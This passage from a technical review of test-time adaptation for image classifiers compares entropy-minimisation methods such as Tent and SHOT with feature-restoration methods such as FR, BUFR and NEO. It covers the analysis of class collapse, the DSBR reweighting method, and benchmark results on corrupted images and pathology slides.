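| Shot noise | 78.5 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 86.3 ± 0.1 | 86.1 ± 0.1 |

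(For pseudo-labelling on sky and shot noise, the paper's per-shift figures differ slightly from its summary.)

On the nine shifts where normalisation gave at least 40% accuracy, SHOT-IM exceeded 70% and SHOT exceeded 80%. They failed only among the four shifts where normalisation gave less than 10%. No shift had a normalisation accuracy between 8.1% and 40.7%, so the experiment cannot show how low that accuracy must be before the methods start to fail.

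Even among those four, adaptation sometimes recovered from a low starting accuracy. SHOT-IM recovered fully on inverse, and SHOT recovered fully on inverse and largely on bricks, with almost no variation between runs. The diversity term probably helps, because it can push some images back over a boundary. SHOT also uses centroid pseudo-labels and a source model trained with softened labels. Eastwood and colleagues changed both at once, so their results don't show which of the two led to the recovery on bricks.

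SHOT-IM also needed plenty of data. In a separate test, its average accuracy across all shifts was 48.3% with five images per class, 54.7% with 50 and 73.4% with 400. Normalisation alone gave 46.2% in the main experiment.

### Dependence on the starting point

On grass, SHOT-IM's accuracy had a mean of 42.4% and a standard deviation of 40.9 points. No run could score below zero or much above 87%, so some runs must have ended near the top of that range and others near the bottom, and the mean probably doesn't describe any of them well.

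After batch-normalisation adaptation, the models started with an accuracy of 6.1% on grass, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, so initial accuracy did not distinguish the runs that succeeded from those that failed. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the initial clustering of the features made the difference. This is consistent with the information-maximisation loss, which is equally low for every confident and evenly balanced assignment of clusters to classes. With 47 clusters and 47 labels, there are 47! such assignments (about 10⁵⁹), and only one is correct. Because the loss does not favour the correct assignment, reaching it depends on the starting point.

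The evidence for this is indirect, because a new seed can also change the order of the batches during adaptation, and Eastwood and colleagues did not report an experiment that varied that order while holding the source model fixed. Either way, one successful trial on a severe shift is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

### Tent from MNIST to SVHN

In an early case of this kind, Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network from MNIST's handwritten digits to SVHN's house numbers, and the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

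Tent worked well in the opposite direction, from SVHN to MNIST. The error on MNIST was 18.2% without adaptation, 15.7% with new normalisation statistics, and 8.2% after ten passes of Tent. The asymmetry probably arises because a network trained on varied street photographs has learned to ignore colour and clutter, which prepares it well for plain digits, while a network trained on MNIST never had to learn this.

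Two methods that train on source and target data together reached errors of 38.7% and 45.5% on the hard direction, and Wang and colleagues concluded that success there required the source data. They did not report the error with normalisation alone, so it is unclear how severe the shift is by Eastwood and colleagues' definition, or how much of the damage came from the entropy steps. SHOT's original digit experiments do not help, because Liang and colleagues did not run it from MNIST to SVHN. They ran it from SVHN to MNIST and in both directions between MNIST and USPS (another set of handwritten digits).

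Eastwood and colleagues ran a related test on MNIST digits placed over coloured patches of photographs. Normalisation alone gave 59.1% accuracy. Pseudo-labelling lowered it to 43.1%, SHOT-IM raised it to 66.9 ± 9.3%, and SHOT reached 94.4 ± 3.1%. Plain pseudo-labelling can therefore lower accuracy even when most of the model's initial predictions are correct.

### Do pretrained models start with better separation?

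The EMNIST-DA network is tiny by current standards and had been trained only on clean characters. Eastwood and colleagues also tested a much larger network, a ResNet-101, on VisDA-C. They trained it on the benchmark's computer renderings, either from scratch or after pretraining on ImageNet, and then adapted it to the photographs.

| VisDA-C accuracy (%) | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
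| Renderings (source data) | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Photographs, unadapted | 10.4 | 47.0 |
| Photographs, batch-normalisation adaptation | 15.9 | 65.2 |
| Photographs, SHOT | 17.1 | 82.9 |

Both versions were almost perfect on the source data, so source accuracy did not predict the difference between them. The severity of a shift evidently depends on both the model and the data, since the same photographs were a severe shift for one network and a moderate one for the other. Pretraining helped where size alone did not, probably because ImageNet had taught the network features that separate real objects.

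Pretraining on a much larger scale does not remove the problem. In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) used the true labels of CIFAR-100-C to measure the spread of CLIP's image features on clean images and under 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. As the corruption got stronger, the variance between class averages and the variance within classes both shrank. The between-class variance had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

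Their explanation uses a simplified two-class model. Each feature vector contains a class signal of squared length m², irrelevant content r, a displacement d² that the corruption adds to every image alike, and random noise n. The last two grow with the corruption strength s. CLIP scales every feature vector to length 1, so the parts compete for a fixed total:

between-class variance = m² / (m² + r + s²d² + s²n)

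within-class variance = (r + s²n) / (m² + r + s²d² + s²n)

With m² = 4, r = 4, d² = 3 and n = 1, raising s from 0 to 2 cuts the between-class variance from 0.50 to 0.17 and the within-class variance from 0.50 to 0.33, so the classes move closer together faster than each one tightens. Noise lowers the ratio of between-class to within-class variance and mixes the classes. The shared displacement cancels out of that ratio. It shrinks the clusters and the distances between them by the same factor without mixing the classes, so an adaptation method could in principle undo it.

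Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, studied how entropy minimisation affects features that corruption has already compressed. They ran Tent on CLIP and six related models at the highest corruption level. The table shows their results for one version of CLIP with a vision transformer.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C: unadapted | Tent | CIFAR-100-C: unadapted | Tent | ImageNet-C: unadapted | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
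| Noise | 44.7 | 24.0 | 22.1 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 6.1 |
| Blur | 63.6 | 65.5 | 38.4 | 41.9 | 21.4 | 23.9 |
| Weather | 76.5 | 84.8 | 49.2 | 51.7 | 38.1 | 39.0 |
| Digital | 55.8 | 64.3 | 30.0 | 42.7 | 23.5 | 26.9 |

Tent helped with every corruption family except noise, where it cut accuracy by roughly half or more. On CIFAR-10-C, noise also made the features of different images most similar. The average cosine similarity between two images' features, which would be 1 if the model gave every image the same features, was 0.79 on clean images, 0.82 to 0.85 for weather and most blurs, and 0.90 to 0.92 for noise. Tent's mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was still slightly higher than the unadapted model's (62.0% against 61.2%), so the benchmark average hides the difference between noise and the other families.

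Under Tent, six of the seven models failed on at least some CIFAR-10-C corruptions, assigning most of the images to one class. Only MetaCLIP avoided this, and its accuracy improved from 75.9% to 84.5%. High initial accuracy did not guarantee success. On the corruptions where EVA-CLIP failed, its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 44.2% and the average similarity of its features rose from 0.70 to 0.93, so Tent had merged features that were fairly well spread at the beginning. Kang and Guo did not retune any method for each model, so a smaller learning rate might have prevented some of these failures.

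Methods that reset after every image avoid this kind of runaway failure, but they may gain very little. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods under the same conditions. TPT, one such method, raised CLIP's accuracy from 57.2% to 59.9% on four natural variants of ImageNet, but only from 25.51% to 25.55% on ImageNet-C. TPT tunes only the text prompt, so it cannot separate the image features of classes that a corruption has pushed together. BATCLIP, which adjusts the image encoder, did best on ImageNet-C, with 30.9%. However, ECALP reached 29.8% without changing the encoder, by spreading labels between similar images, so the features must still have contained some usable structure.

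## Adapting by restoring the source features

Entropy minimisation adjusts predictions, so it depends on the source model already grouping most target images roughly correctly. Eastwood and colleagues proposed Feature Restoration (FR), which adjusts the features instead. It retrains the feature extractor until its features have the same distribution on the target data as they had on the source data, and it does not reward confident predictions.

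### Measurement shift

Eastwood and colleagues treat an image X as the joint result of a latent variable L and a domain variable E:

X = m(L, E)

For a tissue slide, L describes the tissue itself, E covers the stain and the scanner, and m is the process that turns them into an image. The label depends on L. Write mₛ(L) and mₜ(L) for the images that the source and target hospitals would make of the same tissue, and gₛ for the source model's feature extractor. Restoration means finding a new extractor gₜ such that, for every L,

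gₜ(mₜ(L)) = gₛ(mₛ(L))

Once the source features are restored, the same tissue produces the same features at both hospitals, so the classifier head needs no change. A measurement shift is a domain change where restoring the source features is enough to restore the model's performance.

New scanners, different stains, and changes in lighting or weather typically fit this definition. Eastwood and colleagues also include the standard image corruptions, such as blur and noise. Severe blur can permanently destroy detail, and then no extractor can satisfy the equation exactly.

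Other shifts require new features. In Office-31, the "desk chair" objects look very different in the source and target collections, so the concept has changed. In VisDA-C, the source class "person" contains only two computer-generated people, rendered from various angles and under different lighting. A network can learn peculiarities of those two figures that don't help it recognise people in photographs. Even when Eastwood and colleagues made the simple change of moving MNIST digits within the frame, their best method scored 64.5%, about the same as no adaptation (64.6%).

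### Matching means and variances

Batch-normalisation adaptation is the simplest way to restore the source features. It matches each channel's mean and variance, but not the shape of its distribution or its relationship to other channels.

The shape of a feature's distribution can matter a great deal. On clean CIFAR-10 images, many features have two peaks, which Eastwood and colleagues interpret as "present" and "not present". Impulse noise merges the peaks into one while leaving the mean about the same, and rescaling cannot separate them again. On this corruption, normalisation reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for the best version of FR.

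Replacing the statistics all at once can also cause problems if the method then trains the scales γ and shifts β, because their initial values suit the source statistics. *Skeleton-Guided Progressive Test-Time Adaptation for Thin Curvilinear Structures* (2026) therefore blends the source statistics with those of the target image, starting close to the source and giving the target more weight as the stream continues.

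### Feature Restoration

FR stores a histogram of each feature and each logit, which records the shape of its distribution as well as its mean and spread. The developer trains the source model in the usual way, then runs the source data through it once more and saves, for each feature and logit, the lowest and highest values and the share of images in each of several equal-width bins (eight in the experiments).

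FR uses soft binning, in which a softmax divides each feature value among nearby bins, so the shares change smoothly as the value changes. Ordinary counting would provide no useful gradient, because a small change in a feature usually leaves it in the same bin. For ImageNet, the histograms need about 0.5 megabytes, compared with 173 for the model and 138,000 for the images.

At the target hospital, FR freezes the classifier head and trains the feature extractor on unlabelled images. If s is a stored histogram and t is the matching histogram on the current target batch, the difference between them is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence:

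D(s, t) = ½ Σᵢ sᵢ log(sᵢ / tᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ tᵢ log(tᵢ / sᵢ)

where i runs over the bins. The loss is the sum of D over all features and all logits.

Take a feature with two bins, low and high. On the source data, 80% of images fall in the low bin and 20% in the high one, but the target images split evenly. The two sums are

- 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.193
- 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.223

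so D is their average, 0.208. If training moves the target split to 70% and 30%, D falls to 0.027. It reaches zero at 80% and 20%, and would rise again if training went further.

A toy example from Eastwood and colleagues shows how this differs from minimising entropy. Source inputs lie near −1 for one class and near +1 for the other, and the model classifies them by sign. The new domain adds 2 to every input, so all become positive. Entropy minimisation could then push both groups further from the boundary. FR can subtract 2 to match its stored histogram, which has half its values near −1.

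### Training from the bottom up

Plain FR updates every layer of the feature extractor at once. Bottom-Up Feature Restoration (BUFR) uses the same loss but starts by training only the first block of layers. It unfreezes the next block after every 30 passes over the data, lowering the learning rate as more blocks become trainable. If the early layers recover their old outputs, the later layers can keep what they learned from the source data.

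Swapping black and white, which normalisation alone may not correct, shows how a change to one layer can be enough. If a first-layer filter computed w·x + b on the original image x, changing its weights to −w and its bias to b + Σw gives the inverted image an output of

−w·(1 − x) + b + Σw = w·x + b

which is the original output, so every later layer receives its usual input (except near the image borders).

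Eastwood and colleagues saw something similar on the crystals shift, which disturbed every layer of the network. Training only the first layer brought activations in all later layers back close to their source distributions. On several shifts, accuracy had largely recovered after BUFR had trained two blocks.

Whether restoration works can depend on the schedule. FR and BUFR use the same loss, but on the sky shift FR reached 15.3 ± 6.8% and BUFR reached 84.6 ± 0.2%.

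### Results on severe shifts

The table compares several ways of matching the source features on EMNIST-DA, the set of shifted handwritten characters. Eastwood and colleagues also measured how well each method restored the features. They ran clean characters through the source model and shifted copies of the same characters through the adapted model, then averaged the distance between the two sets of features.

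| Method | All shifts: accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Feature distance | Sky: accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 46.2 | 30.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 52.4 |
| Training to match each feature's mean and variance | 51.8 | 26.7 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 51.6 |
| Training to match means and all covariances | 67.9 | 17.4 | 2.0 | 29.8 | 45.8 |
| FR | 74.4 | 12.9 | 1.8 | 15.3 | 58.0 |
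| BUFR | 86.1 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 84.6 | 5.6 |
| Training on target labels | 86.8 | 7.3 | not reported | 85.7 | 7.0 |

BUFR's accuracy was within about a point of that from training on target labels, and its calibration was better. SHOT-IM reached 70.3% accuracy with a feature distance of 2.9, close to the unadapted model's 3.2, so it had evidently learned other features that separated many of the characters. Methods with smaller feature distances tended to have lower calibration errors (rank correlation 0.6).

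BUFR also needed far fewer images than FR. With five images per class, or 235 in total, BUFR reached 78.0% accuracy and FR reached 50.8%. Even with 400 per class, FR reached only 75.6%, so most of this efficiency comes from the bottom-up schedule.

On the corrupted photographs, BUFR was more accurate than the entropy-based methods, reaching 89.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 68.5% on CIFAR-100-C. Its ECE on CIFAR-100-C was 14.5%, lower than Tent's 25.7% but slightly higher than the 12.5% for normalisation alone. This is probably because restoring the logits also restores the source model's confidence, which is too high if accuracy has not fully recovered.

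| BUFR | Accuracy on source data (%) | Accuracy on target data (%) | Shortfall (points) | ECE on source data (%) | ECE on target data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-DA | 89.4 | 86.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 95.3 | 89.4 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 76.4 | 68.5 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 14.5 |

The final ECE is roughly the shortfall in accuracy plus the source model's ECE, so restoration calibrates a model well only if it recovers most of the lost accuracy. When FR failed on the sky shift, its ECE was 58.0%.

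FR can run online. In one pass over CIFAR-10-C, it reached 85.9% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for Tent. On CIFAR-100-C, it was slightly less accurate than Tent (62.7% against 63.1%). BUFR is harder to run online because the user rarely knows how many batches will arrive and so cannot easily divide them among the blocks.

### Results on tumour patches

Eastwood and colleagues tested restoration on the *WILDS* tumour patches, which involve a real change of stain and scanner. They also varied the number of unlabelled patches available for adaptation.

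| Average over four hospitals (%) | Accuracy, 5 patches per class | 50 per class | 500 per class | All (over 15,000 per class) | ECE, 50 per class | ECE, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 82.6 | 83.7 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 82.5 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 90.6 | 13.8 | 8.8 |
| SHOT-IM | 82.6 | 83.7 | 86.4 | 89.9 | 13.8 | 9.7 |
| FR | 84.6 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 89.5 | 12.1 | 9.8 |
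| BUFR | 84.5 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 89.7 | 11.1 | 9.6 |

With all the data, pseudo-labelling had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE, though its lead in accuracy was no larger than the variation between runs. Eastwood and colleagues describe this dataset as ideal for entropy minimisation, because it has only two classes and plenty of target images, and normalisation alone gives 84% accuracy. BUFR's calibration advantage also disappeared. The source model was 99.3% accurate at its own hospital, so restoring its confidence left BUFR almost certain of every prediction.

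With 50 patches per class, only FR and BUFR clearly improved on normalisation, and BUFR made about a fifth fewer errors than the entropy-based methods. A laboratory with a large archive could reasonably choose either entropy minimisation or feature restoration, but one that has just installed a scanner would have more reason to choose restoration.

This comparison is somewhat favourable to all the methods. The small samples contained equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, and a hospital without labels could not ensure that balance or tune the learning rates as Eastwood and colleagues did.

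### Where restoration can go wrong

FR requires statistics that the developer must save before shipping the model. Saving them adds little overhead and doesn't change the training, but a hospital that receives a model without them cannot compute them later.

Matching each histogram separately also does not guarantee that features occur in the right combinations. Suppose two features are both on in half the source images and both off in the rest. If each target image has exactly one of them on, and each is on half the time, their individual histograms are unchanged. Matching the logit histograms as well partly guards against this, because a logit that adds the two features would be 0 or 2 on the source images but always 1 on the target images. Removing the logit histograms from the loss cut FR's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 65.5% to 62.3%, but made little difference on CIFAR-10-C.

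Some shifts leave every histogram unchanged, so FR has nothing to correct. Eastwood and colleagues give the example of data that look the same from every direction, such as a round cloud of points, where the domain shift rotates the cloud and the label depends on one original coordinate. Every projection has the same distribution after the rotation. In the earlier toy example, reversing the sign of every restored value would also match the histogram while making every prediction wrong. Starting from the source model makes that solution less likely.

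A change in class proportions causes a more practical problem. Suppose a feature responds to 90% of tumour patches and 10% of normal ones. If half the source patches contain tumour, the feature responds to 50% of all source patches. At a clinic where only 10% of patches contain tumour, it should respond to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%. The feature works as well as before, but FR would treat the difference as an error. To bring the share back to 50%, the feature would have to respond to at least 44% of normal patches, even if it responded to every tumour patch.

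Eastwood and colleagues measured this effect on VisDA-C, where cars make up 8% of the source images and 19% of the target images. They ran the methods on the original data, then again after balancing the classes in both sets.

| VisDA-C accuracy, pretrained on ImageNet (%) | Original classes | Balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| FR | 73.7 | 82.8 |
| BUFR | 72.9 | 83.1 |
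| SHOT | 82.9 | 85.0 |

Balancing the classes added about 10 points to BUFR's score and only 2 to SHOT's, so different class proportions explain most of BUFR's deficit on the original data. SHOT still scored higher on the balanced data, as one would expect when a shift requires new features.

One option is to model each class's features separately, so that a change in a class's frequency need not distort its feature distribution. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this without gradient steps or source data. But without labels, such a method must use the model's own predictions to assign features to classes.

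### An independent test on regression

FR does not need class probabilities, so it can also adapt models that predict a number, which entropy minimisation cannot do. In *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024) tested FR on four regression tasks. They scored the results by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Their own method, SSA, appears in the last column.

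| R² | Unadapted | Normalisation | FR | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from corrupted photographs of faces | −0.68 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Digit value, from house numbers to handwriting | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Head angle, between men and women | 0.71 | 0.75 | −0.36 | 0.78 |
| House prices, from non-coastal to coastal areas | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

Of the four shifts, FR helped only with the corrupted faces, the one clear measurement shift, and made the model worse on the other three. This fits the limits that Eastwood and colleagues set for their method, but those limits can't fully explain the results, because SSA also matches stored source statistics and improved the model on all four.

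Adachi and colleagues attribute the failures to unused features. Their digit model had 2,048 features, but these varied in only 14 independent directions. Matching every feature separately gives weight to many that hardly affect the output, and can disturb the few directions that matter. Their method, SSA, finds up to 100 directions in which the source features vary most, matches the mean and variance along each, and gives more weight to those with a larger effect on the prediction.

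### Later alignment methods

Most methods from 2025 and 2026 apply alignment to transformers, which usually lack batch normalisation. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) reduces alignment to one subtraction. It keeps a running average of the target features in the last layer before the classifier head and subtracts it from each image's features. It requires no training and uses no entropy or stored source statistics.

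NEO does not need source statistics because of neural collapse, a pattern in which long training gathers each class's features tightly around their average and spaces the class averages evenly around a common centre. Under idealised conditions, including balanced classes, that centre is zero, so the average of the target features equals the displacement caused by the shift. This worked fairly well on a real network under Gaussian noise. NEO's subtraction raised the average cosine similarity between the features of clean and noisy versions of an image from −0.44 to 0.49, while Murphy and colleagues reached 0.51 by subtracting the true average displacement.

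On ImageNet-C, with 512 images per corruption, NEO raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2%, while Tent reached 56.3%. Nearly half of NEO's average gain came from the contrast corruption, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. The gain on each type of noise was only 0.7 points. NEO matched or improved on the unadapted model's ECE in nine of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

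When NEO estimated the average from images of a single class, accuracy on the other 999 classes still rose by over 3 points. It remains unclear how well NEO handles unbalanced data, since subtracting the average of one class could remove the features that identify that class.

Other recent methods depart from pure alignment. *FOZO* (2026) matches stored means and variances but also minimises entropy, so it may bring back some of the overconfidence. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) trains a small adapter in advance to repair features damaged by fifteen known types of corruption, then freezes it. An optional online version tunes the adapter by entropy minimisation. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) leaves the network frozen and uses running target statistics to decide how strongly to correct each image's prediction.

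The clearest evidence of a limit comes from models that answer questions about images. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, tested three of them, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on 765 questions about real-world scenes. Such a model divides an image into patches and passes a feature vector for each one to a language model. For every position in the image, the researchers matched the mean and standard deviation of each feature to the values for clean images:

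x′ = μₛ + (σₛ / σₜ)(x − μₜ)

Corruption at the highest severity had lowered the models' accuracy by 8.1 to 12.3 points. Online matching changed average accuracy by +0.8, −1.7 and +1.6 points. A version that weighted each layer's correction by how far that layer's statistics had drifted gained 1.0 to 1.6 points, or 9–15% of the lost accuracy.

Piórczyński and colleagues trained a more flexible correction, a small network, on matched clean and corrupted patches. No real user would have these pairs, yet the network still recovered at most about a quarter of the loss. They found that corruption moved the features of different images in nearly unrelated directions, so one shared correction could remove only a small part of the change. The same kind of matching recovered most of the loss for a simple classifier that used one averaged vector per image. Averaging apparently cancels much of the variation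 between patches, but a language model needs that variation to answer detailed questions.

As with NEO, contrast was among the corruptions that benefited most, while JPEG compression and pixelation showed no real gain. A shared correction seems to work best when a corruption affects the whole image smoothly. BUFR is less restricted because retraining the early layers can change how the network responds to each patch and its surroundings. Piórczyński and colleagues froze all the weights, so their results do not show whether BUFR would work on these models.

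## How predictions collapse onto a few classes, and how to prevent it

A hospital that receives a model without stored source statistics may have little choice but to adapt it by minimising entropy. The worst outcome is class collapse, in which the model assigns nearly every input to one or a few classes. An overconfident model can still produce useful labels, but a collapsed tumour detector gives nearly every patient the same label with near-total confidence.

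### The constant answer

If a model gives the same class a probability of 1 for every image, the entropy of every prediction is zero, the lowest possible value. These predictions therefore fully minimise entropy, even though they do not depend on the images.

Predictions can collapse even though every image in a batch shares the same scales γ and shifts β, because a constant is the easiest output for shared parameters to produce. A normalisation layer outputs γx̄ + β, so if γ is zero, the output is β for any image. If this layer comes just before the classifier head, all images get the same logits, and a large enough β in the right direction makes the prediction certain.

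A small example shows how training drifts that way. Let d be the logit of class A minus the logit of class B. Seven of ten images have d = 1, the other three have d = −1, and a shared parameter adds s to every d. Minimising entropy pushes each d away from zero with strength |d| × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of class A.

- At s = 0, every image pushes with a strength of 0.20. Seven push towards A and three towards B, so s rises.
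- At s = 0.5, each of the seven pushes with a strength of 0.22, and each of the three with only 0.12.
- Once s passes 1, the model labels all ten images A, and all ten push the same way.

The same seven-to-three split does not always cause collapse. If the images start at d = 3 and d = −3, the drift stops when s is just under 0.8, and no label changes. This happens because near-certain predictions push weakly, and the three B images push harder as they approach the boundary. In this example, collapse requires both a skew and uncertain predictions, and a severe shift tends to cause both.

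### A skew that exists before adaptation

Nielen and colleagues argue that real collapses begin with prediction bias, a skew in the predicted class frequencies that the shift causes before adaptation starts. When a shift has merged two classes, as in the failed tumour adaptation described earlier, tightening the merged group draws in more borderline images and increases the skew for the next update.

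They measured predicted frequencies before and after entropy minimisation in a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, using target images held out from adaptation.

| Shift | Class | True share (%) | Predicted before (%) | Predicted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
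| ImageNet, fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

The unadapted network already classified a quarter of the foggy photographs as geysers, probably because fog makes them look like steaming geysers. Entropy minimisation then moved almost all the others into that class. The initial skew was milder in the shift between hospitals 2 and 4, and adaptation nearly removed it. Entropy minimisation can therefore reduce a skew as well as amplify it, and these four cases do not show where it switches from one to the other.

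SAR's developers attributed collapse to a few images with very large gradients. To test this, Nielen and colleagues measured each image's gradient before adaptation, grouped the images by gradient size, and adapted separately on different groups. Results hardly differed between groups, whether adaptation succeeded or failed. The large gradients seen just before a collapse may therefore be a symptom rather than the cause, although the test doesn't settle this, because an image that starts with a small gradient can have a large one later.

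### A lower bound on the favoured class

Kang and Guo prove a short result about the combined effect of low entropy and a shared top class. Suppose every image in a batch has the same most likely class, k*, and let L be the batch's mean entropy.

1. In any single prediction, no class has a higher probability than the top one, pₘₐₓ. Replacing every log pₖ in the entropy formula with log pₘₐₓ can only lower the result, so H ≥ −log pₘₐₓ, which means pₘₐₓ ≥ exp(−H).
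2. Because k* is the top class for every image, its average probability over the batch is the average of pₘₐₓ, and so at least the average of exp(−H).
3. The function exp(−H) is convex, so its average is at least its value at the average entropy.

Together these give

average probability of k* ≥ exp(−L)

If the mean entropy is 0.5 nats, class k* must have at least 61% of the total probability. At 0.1 nats, it must have at least 90%, and its share approaches 100% as the mean entropy approaches zero.

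The bound rests on a strong assumption, that every image already has the same top class. The labels have then already collapsed, and the bound only shows that the predictions must also become confident. The argument still works when only a fraction q of the images rank k* first. The average probability of k* over all images is then at least q × exp(−L/q), which is 71% for q = 0.8 and L = 0.1.

Kang and Guo argue that the agreement persists during adaptation because an entropy step raises each image's top logit the most, but updates to shared parameters can still change an image's top class.

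### Feature compression in vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP score each class by the cosine similarity between its text features and the image's features, divided by a small temperature τ. Corruption makes the features of different images more alike, which Kang and Guo call feature compression. If all the image features point in nearly the same direction, the class whose text features lie closest to that direction has an advantage on every image.

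To make this precise, they suppose that every image feature, scaled to length 1, lies within a distance ε of one common direction. Let ρ be the lead in cosine similarity that the closest class has over the runner-up along that direction. Moving a feature by ε changes each cosine by at most ε, so the lead can shrink by at most 2ε. If ρ is greater than 2ε, every image ranks the same class first, and with K classes

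average probability of that class ≥ 1 − (K − 1) exp(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ)

Because τ is small, even a modest remaining lead makes the predictions almost certain.

Real corruption does not compress features that much, so it produces only a partial version of the extreme case in the proof. Under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, the average cosine between the features of two images was 0.92, which puts a typical feature about 0.29 from the common direction. The theorem would then apply only with a lead of more than 0.57. Unadapted CLIP still classified 37.9% of these images correctly, whereas a model that always chose the same class would get 10%, because the ten classes are equally common.

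Measurements support a link between compression and collapse. Across the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, unadapted CLIP lost more accuracy where its features were more compressed (correlation 0.91). Kang and Guo count a run as collapsed when the model assigns more than half the images to one class. Tent collapsed on four of the 15 corruptions, where it assigned an average of 80% of the images to one class and made the features even more alike. On the other 11, it made the features less alike, lowering their average cosine similarity from 0.84 to 0.60. As with the two hospital pairs, entropy minimisation helped under milder shifts but did damage under stronger ones.

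### The diversity term and its blind spot

The oldest protection against collapse is the diversity term in SHOT's information-maximisation loss, which favours variety in the average prediction p̄. Minimising that loss is the same as maximising

I = H(p̄) − (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The right-hand form shows that I measures how far individual predictions differ from their average.

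If all the predictions are identical, each equals the average, so I is zero. This is true whether every image receives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 or of 1, 0 and 0. The gradients of the two terms also cancel, so the loss does not affect which class dominates. Kang and Guo conclude that the diversity term gives no protection in the limit of strong compression.

In practice the term is more useful than this suggests, because real predictions are never all identical. The best evidence comes from their own method, CAMA, which adds a further term and sets its weight automatically. On the noise corruptions of ImageNet-C, that weight was 0.01 or less, so the method was almost pure information maximisation. It raised accuracy from 11.9% to 24.6% without a collapse, whereas Tent roughly halved accuracy.

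### Reweighting by predicted class

Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), the method of Nielen and colleagues, keeps the entropy loss but gives each predicted class an equal total weight. For a batch of B images and K classes, the loss is

L = (1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) / (K × P(ŷᵢ))

where ŷᵢ is the predicted class of image i and P is an estimate of how often the model predicts each class. If the model predicts "normal" for 85% of patches and "tumour" for 15%, each normal prediction gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59 and each tumour prediction gets 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33. Each class then supplies half of the total weight. In the ten-image example above, this would exactly cancel the initial push towards class A.

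A batch of 64 images cannot show how often a model predicts each of 1,000 classes, so DSBR keeps a running estimate:

new P = α × old P + (1 − α) × share in the current batch

The running estimate starts with equal shares and normally uses α = 0.9. Without it, a batch of one image would give Tent's loss divided by K.

The method takes about as long to run as Tent. The table shows its balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) on four kinds of medical image.

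| Balanced accuracy (%) | ResNet: unadapted | Tent | DSBR | Vision transformer: unadapted | Tent | DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node patches, five hospitals | 87.4 | 87.9 | 96.5 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 95.6 |
| Tumour patches, four organs | 86.6 | 88.5 | 89.9 | 87.1 | 87.4 | 88.8 |
| Mammograms | 59.4 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 54.4 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Brain-tumour scans | 42.9 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 37.2 | 37.4 | 36.5 |

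On the lymph-node patches, Tent's accuracy ended near 50%, the level of chance, for a substantial fraction of hospital pairs, which its averages don't show. DSBR collapsed on none of the pairs. This supports the prediction-bias account, because DSBR targets only the skew in predictions and still prevented the collapses.

On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, Nielen and colleagues used α = 0.99 to stabilise the estimate over 1,000 classes. DSBR raised the ResNet's accuracy from 31.4% to 49.7%, while Tent reached 32.2%. It raised the transformer's accuracy from 39.8% to 64.9%, while Tent reached 51.9%. DSBR also restored predictions of classes that corruption had suppressed. For example, "African elephant" made up 0.09% of the images but almost none of the unadapted ResNet's predictions, and DSBR raised its share of predictions to 0.04%. DSBR came closer than Tent to the true frequency for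 eight of ten such classes.

Much of the medical gain seems to come from correcting the balance between classes rather than from separating them better. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures separation and does not depend on the cut-off between classes. For a tumour detector, it is the chance that a random tumour patch scores above a random normal one. Averaged over the four datasets, DSBR improved the ResNet's balanced accuracy by 4.2 points but its AUC by only 0.2. On the lymph-node patches, the unadapted ResNet already had an AUC of 97.0%, so it ranked patches well, but its cut-off was often in the wrong place. For such a model, a better cut-off alone might recover part of the gain.

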